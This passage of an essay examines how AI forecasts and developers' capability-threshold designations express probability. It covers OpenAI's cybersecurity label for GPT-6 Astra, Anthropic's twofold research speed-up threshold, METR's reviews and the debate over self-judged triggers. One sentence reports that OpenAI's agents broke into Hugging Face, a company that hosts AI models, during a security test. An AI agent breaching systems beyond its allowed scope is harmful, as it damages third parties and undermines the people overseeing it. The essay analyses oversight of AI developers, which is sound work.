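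Percentiles also don't suit questions about whether an event will happen by a deadline, which need only one probability. In the same January forecasts, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that dismissing every human researcher and engineer would slow progress by only 25%. A 50% cutoff would label this "will not", but she took the possibility seriously and wrote that it could happen that year.

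### What surveys can show

A survey can show what the people who answered believed at the time, how much they disagreed and how their answers changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much the results depend on who is asked. Before an event at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, compared with 16.2% from AI researchers. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may also have affected the answers.

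AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading venues, which avoids some of this bias, but most don't reply. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) pointed out that the 2023 survey had a 15% response rate and that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored it. The survey found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show whether worried and unworried people within each group were equally likely to reply.

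The response rate in 2024 was 10%. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

The question itself may influence respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey for drawing attention to extinction by asking about it. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. This is compatible with half of the researchers in the first survey giving extinction at least a 10% chance, since a person can give a disaster those odds and still worry more about something that is already happening. But that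 figure doesn't show that half of them consider extinction the most urgent problem.

A share of researchers measures how common an opinion is, whereas the share of runs that predict a flood in a calibrated ensemble gives the probability of a flood. If 51% of researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance, 51% isn't the probability of extinction, and the actual chance could be far above or below 10%. Surveying more people would make the estimated share more precise, but it wouldn't correct an error that they all made.

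Short-term forecasts give some idea of how large such errors can be. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the increase that the median expert had expected over more than eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

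## AI developers' risk and capability designations

Forecasters who misjudge an AI system can revise their dates a few months later, but a developer has to decide before releasing a model whether it is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Many developers have promised to base this decision on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they describe in advance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting limits on severe risks. Twelve had published frameworks for managing such risks by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

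### How a designation is made

A designation usually takes four steps.

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability in words. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.
2. The developer tests the model on related tasks and uses the results as indicators.
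3. Staff judge whether the results mean that the model has crossed the threshold.
4. If they decide that it has, the developer applies the safeguards for that level.

In the third step, staff have to choose a probability cutoff for "yes", because tests rarely settle whether a model has an ability. The event definition in the first step also leaves room for judgement. "Many" systems could mean five or fifty, and OpenAI's description doesn't specify how often a model must succeed before it "can" break into them.

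The table compares three developers' thresholds.

| Developer | Thresholds | Probability at which a threshold counts as crossed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Critical: it could open up new routes. | None stated |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2: it could significantly help more capable groups to make novel and far more destructive ones. | None stated |
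| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for several kinds of danger, with early-warning alerts that should go off before a model reaches them. | None stated |

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a severity, and this definition gives only the severity. Google DeepMind's alerts allow for some error in its tests, but outsiders can't tell from an alert how likely it is that the model has already reached the capability level.

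To examine how common such gaps are, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

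The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers had to use their judgement. They also took their standard from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos, so a company could object to the standard. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders then have trouble examining it.

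### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI has more than once applied safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High for biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it made a similar decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first launch treated as High for cybersecurity.

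A precautionary designation like these is a "yes" with a low, unstated cutoff. To rule something out is to judge its probability small enough to ignore. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. It then runs a test that flags 80% of models with the ability and 10% of models without it, and the test doesn't flag this one. The chance that the model has the ability is now

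(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4%

A developer with a 1% cutoff cannot rule out the ability, while a developer with a 5% cutoff can.

More failed tests lower the upper limit on a model's success rate only slowly. If a model fails in all of 30 independent attempts to break into a system, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. An attacker with that success rate would almost certainly get in within 50 attempts. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

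A low cutoff can be sensible when failing to identify a dangerous capability would be very harmful, but "cannot rule out" could describe a 2% chance or a 45% chance. The phrase will also become less informative if developers have to use it for every new model.

Outsiders can't easily check afterwards whether a precautionary designation was right. If a developer adds safeguards and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous, whereas anyone can check a rain forecast by seeing whether it rains. Further testing sometimes shows which is true, and others could then score the developer's probability if it had published one.

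### GPT-6 Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity became more definite over less than four weeks.

| Date | OpenAI's statement or action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra reaches the Critical level |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence suggests that Astra may meet the threshold |
| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold |
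| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations |

The 18 August wording comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. "Cannot rule out", "may meet" and "meets" work as tiers of likelihood, but OpenAI didn't publish the boundaries between them. One reader might take them to mean 10%, 40% and 90%, and another 2%, 20% and 60%. OpenAI attributes the final change to more evidence and additional evaluations, so its estimate probably rose while the cutoff stayed the same, but outsiders can't confirm this without the numbers.

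OpenAI took precautions before it made the designation. In early August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls, and by 18 August it had announced more monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%. OpenAI therefore seems to have used a lower cutoff for precautions than for the formal label, much as flood officers may make phone calls long before they close a barrier. The monitoring was also a response to a breach in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test.

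News coverage can easily change what such statements mean. Reuters kept the doubt in its August headline, which referred to a "possible critical cybersecurity risk". The summary of Constantin's article said that Astra had "neared" a critical threshold, so a reader would probably conclude that it was close to the threshold but still below it. OpenAI's wording, "may meet", expressed uncertainty about whether Astra was above or below the threshold.

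Shortening "cannot rule out Critical" to "Critical" is the opposite mistake. Anyone who did this on 7 August turned out to be right on 1 September, but OpenAI's first statement didn't justify the claim at the time.

In response to the final designation, OpenAI released Astra in stages, with a public version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A yes-or-no label can therefore trigger safeguards that vary by user.

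### Anthropic's line at a twofold speed-up

One of Anthropic's thresholds contains a number. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve as much in one year as they would in two years at the earlier pace.
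- The automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The line refers to the models' progress, not the staff's productivity. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such self-reports may be too high. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' work would have to speed up four to nine times for progress to double, because progress also depends on computing power.

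In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a factor above 2 described as plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The label "less than 2" is correct for 1.97, but an error of under 2% would have reversed it.

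In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. In September, Anthropic still said in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not reached the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

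METR published a separate study on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. The table gives their estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
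|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

By a rough calculation, there is about a 40% chance that the index was growing more than twice as fast as before, if the errors in the 1.9 figure follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The label is therefore "no" with a 50% cutoff and "yes" with a 30% cutoff. The true uncertainty is larger, because the confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of analysis and the index may not reflect less clearly defined work.

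The label also depends on how much of the speed-up has to come from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If the total speed-up is a factor of 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have produced a factor of about 1.7. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would be met only if the total reached 2.25. Anthropic's rule requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, so the total is the figure to compare with 2.

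Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered Anthropic's forecasts for future models and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing speed-up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the details would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges.

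A few days later, in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. In a share-sale filing the next day, Anthropic said that it *had* met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

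The filing's "yes" is therefore a forecast that Anthropic has turned into a label. Anthropic didn't say how likely the expected speed-up is, when it should happen or which models will cause it. Its incentives also differed between the two documents. The sale could raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and a company that fails to warn investors about a risk may face legal claims. That could justify a lower cutoff for a "yes" in a prospectus than in a system card, although there is no public evidence that Anthropic reasoned this way.

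### Starting from an acceptable risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that developers decide how much risk to accept, work out which capabilities would exceed that risk threshold, and then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds when making decisions. Working out which capabilities are too risky requires a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm.

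Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a major biological attack. The risk model assumes a 20% chance each year that someone makes a serious attempt, and a 1% chance that such an attempt succeeds without AI. Raising the chance of success to 1.5% would add 20% of 0.5 points, or 0.1 points, so the capability threshold is 1.5%. If safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from getting any help, the developer can release a model that would otherwise raise the chance of success to 6%.

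The same 0.1-point limit can be used to set a probability cutoff for "cannot rule out". Suppose a model may have an ability that would add 0.5 points to the annual risk without safeguards. If the probability that the model has the ability is q, the expected increase in risk is 0.5q points. This exceeds the limit when q is above 0.1/0.5, or 20%, so the developer should apply safeguards above that probability. If the ability would add 5 points, the cutoff is 2%.

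These calculations are only as good as the risk model. If the annual chance of an attempt is 10% instead of 20%, the first capability threshold moves from 1.5% to 2%. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and they warn that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk society should accept.

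Regulators in other industries sometimes use two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a regulator can ask whether further precautions are worth their cost.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, put more emphasis on acting before good estimates exist. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends generous safety margins and comparisons with what people could do without the model. The researchers accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a wide range instead of a clear line, so they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. The recommendations also cover gradual harms such as discrimination and misinformation,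 for which a single trigger is harder to define.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and to leave a safety margin. They must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their models have reached so far, and may give this estimate as a probability distribution. The code doesn't set a single acceptable probability of harm, so two companies can comply with different limits.

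### The dispute over yes-or-no triggers

A promise to add safeguards needs a fixed threshold at which it takes effect, so that staff, regulators and courts have something to check. If a company promises only to be "more careful as risks grow", almost nothing it does would clearly break that promise. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

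The main objection is that developers judge themselves. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but both bodies belong to OpenAI or the foundation behind it. Outside review can find problems that a company has missed or played down. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the access it needed to make such criticisms.

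Even a commitment with dates can be hard to check. At the end of November, Anthropic said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from techtrenches.dev, objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for either date.

Developers can also change the threshold. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework while deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level. The new rules could be stricter, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to avoid a "yes". Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. They recommend a record of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a sensible revision from an unjustified weakening.

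A third objection is that the label doesn't show how close a model is to the threshold. Speed-ups of 1.1 times and 1.97 times both get a "no" under Anthropic's twofold rule, but a government would have much more reason to prepare for the second.

A safety margin helps with this by triggering action early. The upper end of METR's interval for the benchmark index was about 1.5 times its central estimate. To act whenever the upper end reached 2, Anthropic would need a trigger at an estimate of about 1.4. September's estimate of 1.5 or more would have met it. But this amounts to a probability cutoff of about 2.5%, so it would cause more false alarms, and staff may take repeated false alarms less seriously.

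Tiers would also give more warning. With an alert at 1.5 and the full threshold at 2, readers could tell 1.1 from 1.97, but not 1.6 from 1.97, since both of those would trigger only the alert. A developer could take less demanding precautions at the alert and save the more demanding ones for the threshold.

Publishing a probability beside the label would distinguish all of these cases. A developer could still give a low estimate, but an outside evaluator could publish its own beside it. A single percentage would also reveal much less about Anthropic's research methods than the evidence the company redacted. METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the line, which could mean a 15% chance or a 45% chance, and a regulator with a 30% cutoff would treat those two estimates differently.
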